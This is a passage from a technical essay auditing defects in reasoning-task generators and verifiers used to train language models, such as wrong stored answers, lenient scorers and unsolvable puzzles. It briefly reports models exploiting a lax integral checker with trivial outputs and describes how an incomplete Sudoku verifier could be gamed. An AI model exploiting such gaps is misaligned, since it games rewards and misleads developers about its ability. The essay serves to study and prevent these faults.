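The linking class is animals, and neither premise covers all animals. The argument is therefore invalid, but it passes the checker, which tests only the terms in the conclusion. The generator labels such arguments valid, so the reward goes to models that commit the fallacy rather than those that spot it.

The `family_relationships` task reverses some in-law relationships. Suppose Ruth is the mother of Anna's husband, and the question asks how Anna is related to Ruth. The correct answer is daughter-in-law, but the stored answer is mother-in-law. A model could learn this reversal as easily as the correct relationship.

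Other faults affect particular expressions. The `power_function` task prints negative bases without brackets, so a question about (−2)² appears as −2². By convention, −2² equals −4, but the stored answer is 4. Odd powers are unaffected, since (−2)³ and −2³ are both −8. SynLogic's `operation` task evaluates repeated powers from left to right, which gives 64 for `2**3**2` instead of the conventional 512.

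The defect in `simple_geometry` seems less harmful than some others on the list. The task describes a convex polygon and asks for a missing angle, but the generator only ensures that this angle is positive. A four-sided polygon with angles of 40, 50 and 60 degrees would need a fourth angle of 210 degrees, which is impossible in a convex shape. A model that subtracts the known angles from 360 still gets the stored answer, and the task is meant to teach that calculation.

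### Why low scores do not reveal false acceptances

The auditors could not have found the fault in `game_of_life_halting` from the sampled answers. They flagged answers that scored below 1, but every nonempty answer to this task scores exactly 1, so the small model would have seemed to have mastered it.

A low score for a correct answer means that either the reference is wrong or the scorer is too strict. Reasoning Gym user RawthiL tested a model and found a scorer that was too strict. *Codeio misleading prompts*, RawthiL's report on the project's GitHub page, describes a task that gives a program and its input and asks for the output as a JSON object, a format that pairs names with values. The model answered `{ "d": 0, "c": 11, "o": 91 }`, which has the right values in the requested form, but it scored 0 because the stored answer was the plain list `[0, 11, 91]`.

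A false acceptance gives no such warning, so to find one, somebody has to read the scorer's code, submit answers known to be wrong, or examine answers that earned full marks.

*Veritas* (2026) audited AI agent benchmarks, which test models on longer tasks such as fixing software, by reviewing source code and trying deliberately wrong answers. For part of the audit, a language model read each verifier's source code and wrote candidate answers to test it. The auditors confirmed the reported defects by running candidates. In 36 of the 106 tasks audited from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the official checks gave full marks to the reference solution with one block of its changes missing. In Agents' Last Exam, 27 of 82 evaluators accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one.

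Across the benchmarks, scoring was more often too lenient than too strict. In Reasoning Gym, faulty scoring accounts for only four of the 13 confirmed defects. This difference may arise because agent tasks are harder to check than puzzles. But flagging low scores also makes wrong reference answers easier to find than lenient scorers, so the small share of scoring faults in Reasoning Gym may partly reflect the search method.

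*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes an audit of verifiers that a language model had written to check proposed counterexamples to mathematical statements. One of the researchers, who had graduate-level training in the relevant areas, judged 177 outputs from trained models, of which the verifiers had accepted 101 and rejected 76. The researchers examined outputs rather than the verifiers' source code because the code used shortcuts that were incomplete in theory but correct on the instances that arose, which made judging it slow and largely subjective.

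This approach measures the verdicts that training depends on, but it can easily miss rare errors. If one accepted output in a thousand is wrong, a sample of 101 has about a 10% chance of including one. Training can make a rare error common, so auditors would need to repeat the sampling as the model changes. Reading the source code can reveal the error before any model has produced it.

### How far the counts can be trusted

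Sileo and colleagues acknowledge that the audit was retrospective and covered one version of each library, and that the reviewers knew which library they were examining. They had also applied the same kind of audit to their own library, Reasoning Core, throughout its development, so comparing its number of known defects with those of the other two would be unfair.

The share of instances affected varies by task, so the 13 defective tasks do not mean that 12% of Reasoning Gym's instances are wrong. The fault in `game_of_life_halting` affects every instance, but the one in `calendar_arithmetic` occurs only when a period runs past the end of the year. The fault in `time_intervals` affects one date format, for which the program deletes the time and time zone before calculating the answer.

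The list is probably also incomplete. It leaves out faults that appear only under other settings, such as one in SynLogic's `web_of_lies`, a puzzle about who is telling the truth. In its extended mode, the generator treats "at least one person lies" as the opposite of "at least one person tells the truth", although both can be true of the same group. The JSON mismatch that RawthiL reported is also missing from the 13. The maintainers may have fixed it before the audit, or the auditors may have missed it or considered it minor.

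Other users had already made their own repairs. In *Multilingual Reasoning Gym*, Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) translated the library's templates and changed some of the original prompts and verification code to fix errors. They adjusted or fixed 20 of the 94 tasks they translated, although many of these changes were made to ease translation.

The Reasoning Gym list describes commit 49b0713, and later versions may include fixes. A user can test for the most serious scoring fault in a few seconds by submitting a nonsense answer to `game_of_life_halting`.

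### What the defects did to trained models

The audit did not measure how much these defects changed any trained model. The example training configuration that Stojanovski and colleagues print uses ten tasks, none of which is among the 13. Their other runs used mixtures of tasks from categories such as logic and games, which include `syllogism` and `tsumego`, so the defects may have affected some of those runs.

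Their evaluation of existing models was more exposed, because its settings include 12 of the 13 tasks. If `game_of_life_halting` already had its fault at the time, every model that gave any answer would have scored 100% on it. This would have raised a model's average across roughly 100 tasks by at most about one percentage point, but made the score for that task useless.

Sileo and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, once on Reasoning Core and once on Reasoning Gym. After 6,000 steps of GRPO, the Reasoning Core version scored 62.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The Reasoning Gym version scored 43.2%, which was lower than before training. The comparison does not show that defects caused the gap, because the two libraries contain different tasks and each run used only one random seed. Sileo and colleagues suspect that the Reasoning Gym run was unstable and treat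 the gap as illustrative.

In the supervised experiments, where models learned to reproduce the stored answers, training on Reasoning Gym worked particularly well. Its defects therefore did not make the whole library useless. But this training never uses the scorer, so the result provides no evidence about the scoring faults.

One could test the harm directly by training models on the audited version and on a repaired version, with the same tasks and seeds, much as Zhang did with the leaky and hardened MBPP tests. Judging by the experiments with planted errors, the harm would probably be greater in tasks such as `boxnet` and `syllogism` than in `calendar_arithmetic`, where dates are occasionally wrong.

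## Checking that instances are solvable and have one solution

Checking each finished puzzle would have caught several of the defects in Reasoning Gym and SynLogic, including the Futoshiki grids that contradict their own inequality signs. Such a check can test whether a puzzle has a solution, whether it has only one, and whether a solver can reach it within the limits on moves, time or output length. A puzzle can pass the first test and fail the other two. For example, a maze may have many routes to the exit, all longer than the move limit.

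### Knights and knaves

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, every islander is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. A statement is therefore true exactly when its speaker is a knight. With two islanders, A and B, there are four combinations to test. The table shows which combinations fit each of three puzzles.

| A | B | A says "I am a knave" | Each calls the other a knave | A says "At least one of us is a knave" |
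|---|---|---|---|---|
| knight | knight | no | no | no |
| knight | knave | no | yes | yes |
| knave | knight | no | yes | no |
| knave | knave | no | no | no |

The first puzzle has no solution, because a knight who said "I am a knave" would be lying and a knave who said it would be telling the truth. The second has two solutions, because one islander must be a knight and the other a knave, but either could be the knight. In the third, A cannot be a knave, because the statement would then be true. So A is a knight, the statement is true, and B must be the knave.

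If the verifier compares answers with a stored one, only the third puzzle is safe to use. The first has no correct answer to store, and the second has more than one, so the verifier would reject a correct answer that differs from the stored one.

### Starting from a solution

The cheapest way to guarantee a solution is to begin with one and build the puzzle around it. Zeng and colleagues do this for Hamiltonian paths, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. Their generator works in three steps:

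1. It puts the points in a random order.
2. It adds a one-way link from each point to the next, which makes that order a valid path.
3. It adds more links at random, which hide the path.

The calculus generator uses the same idea. It creates a random function and differentiates it, and the model must find a function with that derivative. If the generator started with a random function to integrate, the answer might have no formula in elementary functions. The verifier only has to differentiate the model's answer and compare the result with the given derivative.

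The guarantee holds only if later steps cannot destroy the original solution. Adding links leaves a path intact, but the decoy stone in Reasoning Gym's `tsumego` task can spoil the planned capture, and Futoshiki's random inequality signs can rule out the stored grid. A generator should therefore check the stored solution against the puzzle's printed rules after the last random step. This check is quick and needs no solver. It should also cover any claims the prompt makes about the object itself, such as the claim in `simple_geometry` that the polygon is convex.

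Building an instance from a solution does not ensure that the solution is unique, and it tends to favour instances with many solutions. Suppose the Hamiltonian path generator chooses every order of the points with equal probability and then adds a fixed number of links at random. A network with ten Hamiltonian paths could have come from any of ten orders, so it is ten times as likely to appear as a network with one. A path is usually easier to find when there are more of them, so the generated instances will tend to be easier than a fair sample of solvable networks.

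### Drawing at random and rejecting

A generator can also draw a complete instance at random, run a solver on it, and discard it unless it has the required properties. This works even when nobody knows how to build a suitable puzzle backwards from a solution. If a fraction q of the draws pass, the generator needs 1/q draws on average for each instance it keeps.

The solver must receive the same puzzle as the model. If it reads the generator's internal data instead of the printed clues, it can approve an instance whose prompt omits or misprints a clue. The solver and generator can also implement a rule incorrectly in the same way, which is one reason to check stored answers with a separately written solver.

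### Finding one solution, forbidding it and solving again

To test whether a solution is unique, a program can take these steps:

1. Find a solution s, or take the one the puzzle was built from.
2. Add a condition that at least one part of the answer must differ from s.
3. Run the solver again. If it finds another solution, reject or change the instance. If it proves that none exists, s is unique.

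For a puzzle with unknowns x₁ to xₙ and solution values s₁ to sₙ, the new condition is

x₁ ≠ s₁ or x₂ ≠ s₂ or … or xₙ ≠ sₙ

In the puzzle where A and B call each other knaves, the solver might first find that A is the knight and B is the knave. To exclude that solution, the checker adds the condition that A is a knave or B is a knight. The solver then finds the reverse assignment, so the puzzle fails because it has more than one solution. In the puzzle where A says "At least one of us is a knave", the solver finds the same first solution, but adding the condition leaves no other solution, so the puzzle passes.

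The test should forbid the answer the prompt asks for, which may be only part of the full solution. If the mutual accusation puzzle asked how many knaves there are, the answer would be one in both solutions. Adding "the number of knaves is not one" would leave no solution, which would prove that the question has a single answer.

A Sudoku generator can apply the test repeatedly. It starts with a full grid and hides one cell at a time, restoring the cell if the test finds a second solution. On a 9 × 9 grid this takes at most 81 tests. Some puzzles with more than one solution are easy to recognise without a solver. If two digits are both missing from the clues, swapping them throughout the solution gives another solution, so at least eight of the nine digits must appear in the clues.

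### When to accept any valid solution

A generator doesn't need to check that an instance has only one solution if the verifier accepts every valid solution, as the Sudoku verifier from Zeng and colleagues does. The same approach suits Countdown.

Accepting any valid solution is right when the prompt asks for something a program can check completely, such as a route, a plan or a filled grid. But the verifier must then enforce every condition, because a model could exploit any it leaves out. For example, a Sudoku verifier that checked the rows, columns and boxes but not the printed clues would give full marks to the same memorised grid on every puzzle of that size.

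An instance should have exactly one solution when the prompt asks for a fact that the clues are supposed to settle, such as who is lying. Uniqueness is also useful when the task is meant to teach deduction, because a model may be able to guess some cells of a Sudoku with many solutions and still succeed. At the extreme, a blank 4 × 4 grid has 288 solutions and requires no deduction from clues. A unique answer also makes the verifier simpler, since it can compare the output with the stored answer after allowing for differences in format.

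Sometimes the better fix is to change the question. If a network has several shortest routes, the prompt can ask for their length, which is the same for all, or state a rule for breaking ties. Sileo and colleagues use a tie-breaking rule in a task that asks for the shortest text matching a pattern, choosing alphabetically between texts of equal length. Their task on statistics from tables leaves out cases where a small rounding difference could change the answer. For models that learn by reproducing worked answers, they store one standard answer per instance but still write scorers that accept every valid answer.

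### Valid answers that score zero

Some tasks have several valid answers and a verifier that accepts only one. Sileo and colleagues list six such tasks in Reasoning Gym: `survo`, `codeio`, `needle_haystack`, `sentence_reordering`, `letter_jumble` and `caesar_cipher`. They list these separately from the 13 tasks with major defects.

In a Survo puzzle, the solver places numbers in a grid so that the rows and columns have given sums. Suppose the numbers are 1 to 4, both rows must add up to 5, and the columns must add up to 4 and 6. There are two solutions:

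| Solution | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1, 4 | 3, 2 |
| Two | 3, 2 | 1, 4 |

The `survo` scorer compares each cell with the one grid that the generator stored, so if a puzzle had a second solution, the scorer would reject it. Some `codeio` questions give a program and its output and ask for an input that produces that output. If the program counted the items in a list, any list of the right length would be correct, but the scorer never runs the program on the model's answer to check it.

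If k solutions are equally likely to be the stored one, even a perfect model will score only 1/k on average. These false negatives are close to random, so they would mostly slow learning. But if the generator tends to store one kind of solution, such as the one with smaller numbers first, training would reward the model for learning that pattern, even though the prompt doesn't require it.

Sileo and colleagues also found ten SynLogic generators that never establish that their puzzles have only one solution, including those for `numbrix`, `norinori` and `skyscraper_puzzle`. These tasks generally allow a verifier that accepts any valid answer, so the missing test matters mainly when someone grades by exact match against the stored answers.

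### River Crossing puzzles that nobody could solve

Unsolvable instances became the subject of a public dispute in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. They reported that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size and took this as a sign of fundamental limits.

One of the puzzles was River Crossing, in which N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat with k seats. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also present. The boat had two seats for two or three pairs and three seats for larger groups.

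*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, points out that River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs cannot be solved with a three-seat boat. The tests included such puzzles and scored every attempt at them as a failure. Lawsen also says the models correctly recognised that these puzzles were impossible, but gives no River Crossing outputs to support this.

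The impossibility was already known from a related puzzle, in which cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on a bank with missionaries. *LLM+AL* (2025) reproduces computer scientist John McCarthy's 1998 list of variants and notes that a boat for three can take five missionaries and five cannibals across, but not six of each. *River Crossing Problems* (Efimova, 2018) states the same limit as a proposition.

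This limit applies to actors and agents too. If actors outnumber agents on a bank with at least one agent, some actor there is with another actor's agent but not their own, which the rules forbid. Every legal crossing in Apple's puzzle is therefore also legal in missionaries and cannibals, with agents as missionaries and actors as cannibals. Since no legal crossing exists for six missionaries and six cannibals, none exists for six actor-agent pairs.

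A generator could have detected this without using the theorem. It would start from the opening position, list every position that one legal crossing can reach, and do the same from each new position until no more appear. If the finish is not on the list, the puzzle is impossible. Efimova works through a smaller case with four missionaries, four cannibals and two seats, which has 26 permitted positions. The start and finish are in separate groups of 11, and each position can reach only the others in its group.

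*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) counts 2^(2N+1) positions in River Crossing with N pairs before removing unsafe ones, or 8,192 for six pairs. There are at most 298 ways to choose one, two or three passengers from 12 people, so the search would examine fewer than 2.5 million crossings, which a computer can do easily.

Shojaee and colleagues responded by restricting River Crossing to fewer than six pairs in a revised version of their paper. They explained that larger groups need a boat for four, which changes the puzzle's structure. They argue that their main finding still holds because most of the models already failed with three pairs, a solvable instance that needs only 11 moves.

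*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated the experiment with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable instances. The paper states that a puzzle with N pairs and k seats is solvable when k ≥ 4 or N ≤ 2k − 1. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and four seats, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and three seats.

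The large instances are easy because a repeating pattern solves them. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, so every agent stays with their actor. With 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, even among the solvable instances. The impossible instances provide no evidence about the models' reasoning, and they cannot explain the failures with three pairs.

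Impossible instances can also stall training that adjusts difficulty automatically. If 20% of the instances at RLVE's current top level are impossible and the verifier is correct, even a perfect model will average 80% accuracy. Advancing requires 90%, so the model will usually stay at that level.

### Solutions that do not fit within the limits

The same dispute involved puzzles whose solutions were too long to write down. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of N disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^N − 1 moves.

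Lawsen estimates that each move takes ten tokens, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000. The limit in Apple's tests was 64,000, which rules out 13 disks and leaves about 23,000 tokens for reasoning with 12. Shojaee and colleagues removed the sizes above 12 from the revised paper.

But the limit does not explain most of the failures. Shojaee and colleagues report that models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of the 255 required. Lawsen acknowledges that accuracy collapsed well below the theoretical limit and suggests that models stop early to avoid very long answers. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, success still fell as the stack grew, and the model struggled at around eight disks, so output length was not the only obstacle, at least for that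 model.

Before issuing an instance, a generator can estimate the length of the shortest solution and check that it fits within the output limit, with room for working. The task can also call for a shorter form of answer. Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and in a small number of trials most succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. But writing a program tests a different skill from listing the moves, because the same short, well-known program works for any number of disks.

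### How recent systems certify their instances

*VeriWorld* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 11 tasks in simulated 3D environments and certifies solvability differently depending on the task. Each maze comes with a theorem that the goal is reachable, written in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. For two tasks about balls on curved surfaces, the certificate is a deterministic physics simulation. Other tasks are solvable by construction. For example, the flat layout in a box-folding task comes from unfolding a cube. `MovingShooter`, where the agent must hit a moving target, has no separate certificate.

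The maze proofs use a Lean command that runs compiled code and accepts the result, so they rely on Lean's compiler as well as its proof checker. They also address only whether a route exists. VeriWorld doesn't need a unique route, because its verifier passes an agent that reaches the goal by any route. But the agent fails if it runs out of its interaction budget, so a generator would also need to confirm that at least one route is short enough.

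The 12 tasks in *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) are about arguments that can defeat one another, as when new evidence undermines an earlier conclusion. The generator builds a set of premises, rules and preferences, tests whether it involves the kind of reasoning the task is about, and then uses a symbolic engine to work out which claims stand. It discards any set that fails either step.

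ArgGYM also shows how a definition can ensure that a problem has one solution. Suppose two arguments attack each other and nothing else affects them. Some theories of argument allow two outcomes, each accepting one of the arguments, as with the two islanders who call each other knaves. The "grounded" theory accepts neither, and it always gives exactly one outcome. All but one of the tasks use the grounded theory, and the remaining task specifies which theory to apply.

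In six of the tasks, the model must change the set of arguments, for instance so that an accepted claim is overruled. Many changes could do this, so the verifier applies the proposed change, reruns the engine and accepts the change if it produces the required result. Training on ArgGYM's rewards raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success on new instances from 20.4% to 53.3%. That gain reflects the whole design, so it does not show how much the checks contributed.

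*PuzzleClone* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with 86 existing puzzles. People write each puzzle's rules in a formal language, and a program varies the details and uses a solver to find the answers. Before relying on an encoding, they use it to rebuild the original puzzle and compare the solver's answer with the known one. This can expose a badly encoded rule, but it tests only one set of details, so it can miss a mistake that affects only other variants.

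One puzzle gives clues about which foods some students bought and asks which of four statements must be true. Several shopping lists may fit the clues, but the question still has one answer if exactly one statement holds for every list that fits.

*Trace* (Alam, 2026) generates questions about images such as charts, graphs and game boards. It keeps an instance only if its program finds a single answer, the prompt and image agree with the underlying data, and rerunning the generator reproduces the instance exactly. A question about which item in a chart has the largest value would fail the first condition if two items were tied. Rerunning the generator can miss errors, because a faulty program can repeat the same mistake. Alam acknowledges that these checks cannot guarantee a clear question, and also inspects samples from all 1,000 tasks.

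### Solver time and rejected instances

Proving that a solution is unique generally takes more work than finding it, because the solver must rule out every alternative instead of stopping at the first solution. This is rarely a problem for ordinary 9 × 9 Sudoku grids. When the grid can be any size, however, deciding whether a second solution exists is NP-complete even if one is already known, so no known method stays fast on every large puzzle.

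Large puzzles may therefore require a time limit on the solver. If the solver runs out of time, the check has not shown whether the solution is unique. Keeping these puzzles lets in some with several solutions, especially among the largest. Discarding them reduces the risk of incorrect rewards, but leaves only puzzles that this solver can finish checking within the limit.

The computing time also depends on how many instances fail. If each uniqueness test takes a tenth of a second and 90% of instances fail, each accepted instance takes about one second. At that rate, a single processor core would need more than six minutes to produce the 384 prompts that Zeng and colleagues request at a time during training. Generating instances in advance avoids this delay, and Sileo and colleagues store accepted instances for reuse.

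Rejection also changes which puzzles the model sees. Suppose islanders A and B each make one of these six statements:

- The other is a knight.
- The other is a knave.
- We are both knights.
- We are both knaves.
- At least one of us is a knight.
- At least one of us is a knave.

Of the 36 possible pairs of statements, 12 have no solution, 10 have several and 14 have exactly one. A generator that requires a unique solution would reject about 61% of its draws. In all 14 remaining puzzles, one islander is a knight and the other a knave. A model that learned this could guess correctly half the time instead of a quarter of the time. Baseline solvers are meant to expose this kind of regularity. The statement "The other is a knight" never appears in these 14 puzzles.

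Some generators would never produce a puzzle that passes a uniqueness check. For example, suppose every statement in a knights-and-knaves puzzle says either that a particular islander is a knight or that a particular islander is a knave. The puzzle can't have a unique solution, however many islanders there are, because swapping knights and knaves in any solution gives another solution.

Hard puzzles may fail the solvability check more often than easy ones. Xiong and colleagues report having relatively few hard puzzles because larger and more varied ones are more likely to be unsolvable. About 32% of their 83,657 puzzles are hard by their difficulty score. Removing duplicates had the opposite effect, because most duplicates were easy, but it removed less than 3% of the initial set.

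The size of this effect depends on how the generator retries. Suppose it chooses easy and hard settings equally often, and 90% of easy draws pass but only 10% of hard ones. If it chooses the setting again after every failure, only 10% of the accepted instances will be hard. If it keeps the same setting until a draw passes, half will be hard, but each hard instance will take ten draws on average. Deveci and colleagues control the mix in their benchmark by collecting two accepted instances for every combination of task and settings. Rejection can still make some kinds of puzzle more common within a combination, so the accepted instances also need checking for patterns.

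## Computing the reference answer a second way

The solver that checks whether a puzzle has only one solution can implement the rules incorrectly, as can the code that computes the reference answer. SynLogic's Minesweeper generator runs a deduction program on every board but still stores incomplete lists of mines. One way to find such mistakes is to write an independent solver, a second program that computes the answer without using the first one's code, and compare the two results before giving the instance to a model.

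Some generators never solve the finished puzzle. Reasoning Gym's `rectangle_count` task is to count the rectangles in a drawing made of text characters. The stored answer is the number of rectangles the generator drew. If it draws two that overlap at a corner, the shared area forms a third, so the stored answer is 2 when the right answer is 3. In `mahjong_puzzle`, the generator picks the outcome first, then the card that should produce it, and doesn't recheck all the rules afterwards.

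A second solver that read the generator's list of rectangles would also answer 2. It has to count the rectangles in the printed drawing.

### An integral that passed its own check

Reasoning Gym's `intermediate_integration` task asks for the integral of a function. The generator computes its reference answer with SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy has a built-in sine function, but a programmer can also create a blank function and name it "sin". Both print as `sin(x)`. Sileo and colleagues found that one default branch of the generator uses the blank versions of sine and cosine. If the function to integrate is sin(x), the defect can unfold like this:

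1. The generator asks SymPy to integrate the blank `sin(x)`.
2. SymPy has no rule for a blank function, so it returns the request unevaluated, as `Integral(sin(x), x)`.
3. The generator stores that expression as the reference answer, where it should have stored −cos(x).
4. The verifier differentiates the stored answer and gets `sin(x)` back, so the check passes.

The last step succeeds because differentiation undoes integration for any suitable function f:

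d/dx ∫ f(x) dx = f(x)

The check would therefore pass even if nobody knew how to integrate f. It is mathematically correct, but it tests only the derivative, and the task also requires a formula with no integral sign. The generator and the verifier both rely on SymPy having evaluated the integral, so running the same check on more instances would not expose the mistake.

Models can find this gap too. *LADDER* (2025), which describes a method for training models on easier variants of hard integrals, reports that early versions of its checker let models score with trivial outputs such as the integration symbol. This is an exploitable error because the same trick works on every question. Later versions detect such outputs and compare each answer with a numerical estimate of the integral over several intervals. An unevaluated integral, for example, has no value at x = 1, so it fails when a program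 tries to compute a number from it.

The numerical check accepts a relative difference of up to 1%, so it could accept 1.005x² as the integral of 2x, which a comparison of derivatives would reject. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) keeps the exact derivative test but first checks the form of both expressions. If that first check rejects anything containing an integral sign, it stops unevaluated integrals from passing without needing a tolerance.

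### Ways to get a second answer

The most direct remedy is to use a different algorithm. Reasoning Gym's `syllogism` task applies a list of traditional rules but omits one. A second program could ignore the rules and search for counterexamples. With three classes, such as cats, dogs and animals, there are eight kinds of thing, depending on which classes a thing belongs to. Each kind either exists or doesn't, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible worlds. An argument is valid if its conclusion holds in every world where its premises hold. For "All cats are animals, all dogs are animals, therefore all cats are dogs", the search finds a world with a cat that isn't a dog and a dog that isn't a cat, both of them animals. The premises are true in that world and the conclusion is false.

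This kind of brute force needs very little code, so mistakes are less likely, but it only works on small instances. A knights-and-knaves puzzle with 10 islanders has 1,024 possible assignments, and one with 30 has more than a billion. A developer can compare a fast solver with brute force on thousands of small puzzles and then use the fast solver on the large ones, though this check will miss faults that appear only in large puzzles.

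The generator for one logic task in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) also tries every assignment. Its verifier then rereads the puzzle's statements and tests the model's answer against each one. It doesn't use the stored answer, so an error there can't affect the reward.

For larger puzzles, a developer can switch to a different general-purpose solver, but that only catches bugs in the first solver. Z3, the solver Xiong and colleagues use, relies on people to translate the puzzle rules. If a translation is wrong, another solver given the same translation will return the same wrong answer. A second translation, written from the printed puzzle by somebody who hasn't seen the first, is a much stronger check because it can expose mistakes in the first translation.

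*Phasing out Monte Carlo* (2026), a statistics paper, checks its main reference value in several ways. The value is a probability, 6 + 18 ln(3/4), or about 0.82. Three computer algebra systems confirmed the formula exactly, but they started from a derivation that had already reduced the problem to two integrals. A direct numerical calculation and a simulation with 100 million random draws started from the original problem, so they could have caught a mistake in that derivation. Both agreed with the formula as closely as their lower precision allowed.

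Some answers need no solver because a program can run the query or code in the question. In Reasoning Core, Sileo and colleagues run database queries in DuckDB, an existing database program, and Python functions in a restricted environment. The output shows what the software does, which may differ from how a reader understands the prompt. For instance, Python rounds 2.5 to 2, while most schools teach students to round it to 3. Sileo and colleagues found mismatches between Python's arithmetic and ordinary mathematical notation in early versions of their tasks.

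### How much agreement is worth

Suppose two solvers each give a wrong answer on 2% of instances, and a generator keeps an instance only when their answers agree. A wrong answer survives only if both solvers give it. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of instances, so undetected errors affect at most 0.04% of instances. If they always make the same errors, the second solver catches none of them and the rate stays at 2%.

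The table gives the numbers for 100,000 instances, with a case in between.

| How the errors overlap | Only one solver wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3,920 | 40 |
| Half of each solver's errors shared | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| All errors shared | 0 | 2,000 |

The instances in the last column go undetected if the two wrong answers match. Wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, but two unrelated mistakes will rarely produce the same wrong answer when the correct one is a large number.

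A low disagreement rate is therefore ambiguous, because two solvers rarely disagree if both are excellent or if both have the same bug. Undetected errors make up at most e × c of instances, where e is the first solver's error rate and c is the chance that the second solver is wrong when the first one is. Estimating c requires the correct answers to a sample of instances, because it can't be calculated from disagreements alone.

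### Independently written programs that failed together

The classic evidence about c comes from an experiment Knight and Leveson published in 1986. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* studied the practice of running several versions of a program and trusting the majority. Some engineers had also argued that if two versions agreed, the output didn't need to be checked by hand. A generator that compares two solvers relies on the same argument.

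Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to the same specification, and told them not to discuss it. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After every program had passed 200 random tests, they ran them all on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for an input differed from those of a separate, heavily tested version.

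Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. This actually happened on 1,255, and eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

For some pairs of versions, the failures overlapped almost completely. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on all of them. Version 20 failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall, so the expected number of joint failures by chance was less than one.

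About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. When testing whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, and think the specification was clear.

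They caution that the result comes from one fairly small problem and may not extend to others. They conclude only that the gain from multiple versions may be much smaller than multiplying the failure rates suggests, not that multiple versions are useless. Puzzle generators seem just as exposed to this kind of mistake, since two people can easily forget the same rule of syllogisms or both read −2² as 4.

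### Second solvers written by AI

A developer today would probably ask an AI model to write the second solver. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 23 AI models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 initial tests, and 27 of those programs made no mistakes on a million further inputs. Two or more of the other 21 were wrong on 429 of the inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

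Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle can be far larger than the smallest circle that encloses them. Using different programming languages did little to prevent this. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

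Majority votes among three programs still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting a single bad program, which accounted for more than half of individual failures. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their programs shared a fault. So an AI-written solver is worth having, but it should use a different method from the original, not just a different language.

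Developers can also ask several strong models to solve each instance and take the most common answer, but this is a weaker substitute. The models may share a misconception, and they are least reliable on the hard instances, where a check is most useful. *MathDuels* (2026), a benchmark in which models write problems for one another, re-examines a reference answer only when at least one solver's answer differs from it. It may then replace the answer or discard the problem, but it does not catch a wrong reference answer if every solver makes the same mistake.

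### Current practice and solver failures

Recent collections often recompute answers with a program written for each task. *Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) generates visual puzzles from 18 games and pairs each game with its own solver or verifier, which may search a graph, simulate the game or replay a sequence of moves. The program looks for other solutions when a puzzle should have only one, and computes the optimum when the question asks for the best solution. It starts from the generator's internal record of the puzzle, so errors in drawing the image need separate checks. Alam's Trace derives the image, question, answer and verifier from one shared record. This keeps them consistent, but a mistake in the task's calculation affects both the answer and the verifier.

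Few measured disagreement rates exist, but the known defects suggest that they would vary greatly between tasks, from most of SynLogic's Futoshiki grids to an occasional date question in Reasoning Gym.

When two programs disagree, it helps to know which rule they disagree on. The verifier in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) identifies which rule was broken and where, for example where two numbered islands touch in a Nurikabe puzzle. A developer can then check that rule by hand, without solving the whole grid.

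A solver can also crash or run out of time, and a badly written verifier might give a reward when that happens. Sileo and colleagues record verifier failures separately from wrong answers and test generators and scorers independently, so that a failure cannot earn credit, which engineers call failing closed. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a checker for mathematical steps with four possible verdicts: holds, fails, not evaluable and timeout. It interrupts the model only on "fails", which is sensible when a needless interruption is the main risk. A verifier used for training rewards has to give credit only for "holds".

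Failing closed means that a correct answer scores 0 if the solver times out on it. In a group of eight outputs with four correct, one such timeout gives that correct output an advantage of −0.77, the same as a wrong one. Leaving the output out of the group avoids the penalty, but training then no longer discourages outputs that crash the solver, so developers need to watch how often crashes happen.

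### Time, versions and timeouts

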